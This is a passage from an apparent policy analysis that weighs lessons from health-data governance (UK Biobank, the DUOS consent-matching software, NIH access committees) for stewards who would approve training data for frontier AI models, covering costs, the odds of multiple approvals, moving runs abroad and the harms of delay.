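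UK Biobank expected to pay a supplier about £2 million over at least three years for the software that makes the decisions. One part would score each file by how much it might reveal about participants, then rate it green (pass), amber (unclear) or red (fail). Another would score the researcher's credibility, which would affect how staff handle amber files. The software would cost less over three years than one year of manual checks, although the £2 million excludes a separate contract for the interface and the salaries of staff who review amber files.

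A weakness of scoring researchers is that someone who borrowed a registered colleague's account, as happened before the April listings, would also benefit from that colleague's score.

A frontier steward would need fewer people with much rarer skills. If ten specialists spent four weeks on each of 20 runs, the steward would need about 18 of them, assuming each works 45 weeks a year. At £200,000 each, they would cost £3.6 million, about as much as UK Biobank's 80 reviewers. A levy could easily cover that, since a single frontier run can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Recruiting 18 people who could earn more working for the developers would be harder.

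These specialists could read only a sample of the training data. A training set of 10 trillion tokens would take one full-time reader roughly 300,000 years to read. If a random sample of 3,000 documents contained nothing improper, the steward could be 95% confident that fewer than one document in 1,000 was improper. But a thousandth of that training set is 10 billion tokens, enough for 10 million hospital letters of 1,000 tokens each. The steward would need software to search the documents outside the sample.

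### What automated review has achieved

Software can already compare a proposed project with what participants agreed to, which is one part of a committee's job. The Data Use Oversight System (DUOS), from the Broad Institute in Massachusetts, uses a standard set of consent codes to describe each dataset's permitted uses. Applicants describe their projects with the same codes, and DUOS checks whether each project falls within the permitted uses. For example, it would match a health project to a dataset open to general research, because health research is a type of general research.

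In a direct comparison, DUOS reached the same decision as a human committee on all 51 requests (Rahimzadeh, Lawson and colleagues, 2022, *Leveraging Algorithms to Improve Decision-Making Workflows for Genomic Data Access and Management*). *Empirical validation of an automated approach to data use oversight* (2021) reports that the codes could express 118 of the 123 sets of consent limits and all 52 research proposals examined.

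The result is encouraging, but a system that disagreed with the committee 6% of the time would still match it on all 51 requests about once in 20 attempts. How much the result means also depends on how many requests the committee refused. If it had approved 48 of the 51, software that approved everything would have agreed with it 94% of the time. DUOS only advises committees, so the test does not show what would happen if nobody checked its decisions.

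Rahimzadeh, Baek and colleagues (2024), in *A qualitative interview study to determine barriers and facilitators*, asked 17 committee members in seven countries what made it hard to adopt software that helps review data requests. Most reviewed requests manually, using application forms of 3 to 18 pages. They liked the idea of software that would find missing documents and confirm applicants' identities. However, their institutions often prioritized producing new data, and smaller ones had little money for governance. One member thought it might take "something bad happening" before the institution invested in its review process.

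All the interviewees rejected full automation. They doubted that software could judge sensitive questions, such as whether a study might harm a community. Many worked at large, well-funded institutions, so cost may be a bigger obstacle elsewhere. In the survey by Lawson and colleagues, 86% of committee members saw better record-keeping as a benefit of software, compared with 63% who expected faster processing. Good records would be especially useful for frontier training, because a steward could use them to trace every approved model trained on a particular collection.

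Language models can read applications that don't fit a set of codes. *Evaluating large language models for abstract evaluation tasks* compared three models from 2025 with human experts on 160 research abstracts. The models agreed well with one another but only moderately with the experts, and they were much less reliable on subjective criteria. Newer models may do better, but several models that share a blind spot could all approve the same bad application. A steward also should not rely on a developer's own model to review that developer. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Review of Clinical Trial Informed Consent for Data Reuse*, Amugongo, Schaller and colleagues (2026) use language models for the narrower task of interpreting consent forms, and caution that the models can invent information.

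### When one run needs many approvals

If a run needs data from *n* stewards, and each independently approves a sound application with probability *p*, the chance that they all approve is pⁿ. For 20 stewards who each approve 95% of sound applications,

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

Although each steward refuses only one sound project in 20, together they would block almost two-thirds of them. To let 90% of sound projects through, each steward would have to approve about 99.5%.

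With many reviewers, a steward's colleagues also have more chances to notice something it has missed. In the last column below, each reviewing body is assumed to have a 30% chance of spotting a hidden danger.

| Arrangement | Chance that a sound project gets every approval | Chance that someone spots a hidden danger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 separate stewards | 36% | 99.9% |
| 20 stewards with standard terms | 82% | 99.9% |
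| Four pools of five stewards, each with one committee | 81% | 76% |
| One lead steward that decides for all | 95% | 30% |

The row for standard terms assumes that most refusals come from disagreements over contracts and paperwork, and that settling these in advance would cut each steward's refusal rate from 5% to 1%. On these figures, standard terms are the best compromise because all 20 stewards still review the project. A single lead steward is the most convenient option for developers, but it also leaves them only one body to capture. That option could still be a good choice if the stewards spent their combined budgets on one expert team that caught far more than 30% of dangers.

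Real stewards would not decide independently, because they would be judging the same company. If one distrusted it, others probably would too. If their decisions always matched, all 20 would approve 95% of sound projects, the same share as a single steward. The true figure would probably fall between that and the 36% expected if they decided independently. Shared weaknesses would also make the stewards less likely to spot a danger. For example, 20 health committees with no expertise in cyberattacks would be little better than one at recognizing that risk.

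The developer may not need every collection. If any 18 of the 20 were enough, its chance of success would rise from 36% to 92%. Requiring many separate approvals therefore obstructs a training run mainly when each collection is hard to replace.

Retraining makes the problem worse. If all 20 stewards decided afresh on each of four training rounds a year, a sound project would have less than a 2% chance of being approved every time. A steward could instead approve a series of runs and reconsider only if the developer changed something important, such as the underlying model or its permitted uses.

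Health research already has some of these remedies. UK Biobank does not negotiate its access agreement, and its ethics approval covers the projects that use its data, so institutions need not obtain their own. *Simplifying research access to genomics and health data with Library Cards* describes a digital identity that researchers could use with many data holders. Guidance from the Department of Health and Social Care sets common expectations for access to British genomic data.

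A shared application form does not necessarily reduce the number of approvals. Most of the NIH platforms in *Cloud-based biomedical data storage and analysis for genomic research* use the same application route, but which committee decides usually depends on the NIH institute that registered the study. Pooling data can also leave the original owners with a veto. UK Biobank, which combines records from many sources, could not reopen its platform until the public bodies that supply health data were satisfied with its security.

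### Keeping pace with new models

OpenAI released a new version of GPT every two or three months in 2026, going from GPT-5.2 at the start of the year through GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 to GPT-6 Astra by the autumn. Most health committees decide within five weeks, so one ordinary review could fit between releases, but a European health data permit can take eight months, which would be too long.

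With several stewards, the developer has to wait for the slowest. If each of 20 stewards independently had a 90% chance of deciding within five weeks, all 20 would do so only 12% of the time. A fixed deadline would help, but a missed deadline should not count as approval, because a developer could then get approval by overwhelming a steward with paperwork.

New checks take much longer to build than applications take to review. UK Biobank began looking for a supplier of its automated checks in February 2026 and expected the finished system between April and June 2027. At OpenAI's pace, a developer would release five or more models in that time. UK Biobank plans to start with manual checks, which Collins says will have "only limited capacity". A frontier steward would therefore need its tests and staff in place before the first application arrived, and would have to keep updating the tests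 as models improved.

### Moving the run to another country

A developer that needs only one willing steward has much better odds than one that needs 20. If ten countries held suitable records and each independently had an 80% chance of refusing, the developer would still have about an 89% chance of finding at least one that agreed. It wouldn't have to move its headquarters, since a subsidiary in that country could obtain the records, rent computing power and send back the trained weights.

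A steward can make this harder by keeping the data on its own platform. UK Biobank's platform runs on computers in Britain, even when researchers log in from abroad, and the charity refuses institutions in countries under British, American or EU sanctions. These precautions did not prevent the 2026 leak, and they would be harder to apply to a frontier training run. Wellcome provided £20 million to set up UK Biobank's platform, a small fraction of what a leading general-purpose model costs. Developers would also be reluctant to put their model weights on a steward's computers.

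Governments could go further and make the steward's permission a condition of selling the finished model. A developer would then gain little by training abroad unless it also gave up the market. The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to copyright. Under its recital 106, providers that sell in Europe should respect European opt-outs wherever they train. A recital only guides how courts read a law, so a steward would need a binding rule. Even that rule would not cover a developer that used the model only inside the company or released the weights for free from another country.

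Stewards could also agree to honour one another's refusals, or at least keep a shared register of them. A register would stop a developer from hiding that a steward in another country had found its project unsafe.

### The harm from delay

Delaying research can harm patients, and abrupt delays are especially damaging. After UK Biobank's platform closed suddenly, researchers told the organisation about missed or threatened thesis deadlines, conference submissions and milestones for funded projects. Only 97 of almost 1,300 support requests in the first two weeks concerned the incident, but many researchers may have seen no point in writing. UK Biobank later extended all projects by six months. Nobody appears to have estimated how much the lost time will harm patients.

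The harm from delaying a frontier model has to be weighed against the harm that a review might prevent. If a clinical assistant would save 1,000 lives a year, holding it back for three months would lead to about 250 more deaths. A review that caused this delay would, on average, save as many lives as it lost if it had a 1% chance of preventing a disaster that would kill 25,000 people. Health stewards' records provide no estimate of that chance. The case for review is stronger if the steward works alongside the developer's own safety tests, so that the review adds weeks instead of months.

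Developers may also argue that delay helps less careful competitors, who will train without asking anyone. This is a good argument when the data are easy to copy or replace, though a steward has little leverage in that case. When the data exist only on the steward's platform, competitors have to apply too. A developer can't convincingly claim both that a collection is too unimportant to justify a review and that waiting for access would make the company lose its lead.

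Voluntary rules would still penalise the developers that followed them. The law should therefore apply the same review and levy to every developer above a certain size, including foreign ones that sell in the country. Companies that had met earlier conditions could have their paperwork checked faster, but they should still undergo the full capability tests, because a company with a good record can build a dangerous model.

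### Which health findings carry over

A finding from health research is more likely to apply to frontier training if its cause is also present there. Stewards lose control of downloaded data because files are easy to copy and contracts bind only those who sign them, which would be equally true with a frontier developer. Foresight was not independently scrutinised because advisers had approved a broad programme before anyone proposed the model, and this could happen even more easily with a general-purpose system that its developer keeps changing. The evidence on conflicts of interest should also apply, since a frontier steward would depend on fewer and richer applicants.

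Findings about technical methods apply only partly to frontier AI. DUOS could check whether consent terms allow commercial training, but it could not determine what else the finished model might do. Attacks that extract patients' details from small models are worth trying on large ones, but a safe result for a small model does not establish a safe limit for a frontier system. UK Biobank's estimate that it would need 80 reviewers is a poor guide to staffing because it reflects the biobank's thousands of projects. A steward overseeing only five or six developers could station inspectors at each company, which no biobank could do for all its users.

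The deterrent effect of losing access probably does not carry over to frontier developers, because they can usually train on other data. Health committees have also never had the job of judging dangerous capabilities, so they have no track record that could be applied to frontier models.

A frontier steward would also find it harder to learn from experience. The NIH could find patterns in its 38 violations because it had approved more than 42,000 requests. At the same rate, a steward that approved 20 runs a year would see one violation about every 55 years. If it approved 100 runs over five years without a disaster, the risk of one could still be as high as 3% per run. The steward would have to learn mainly from near misses, invented applications with hidden faults, and problems that developers were required to report.
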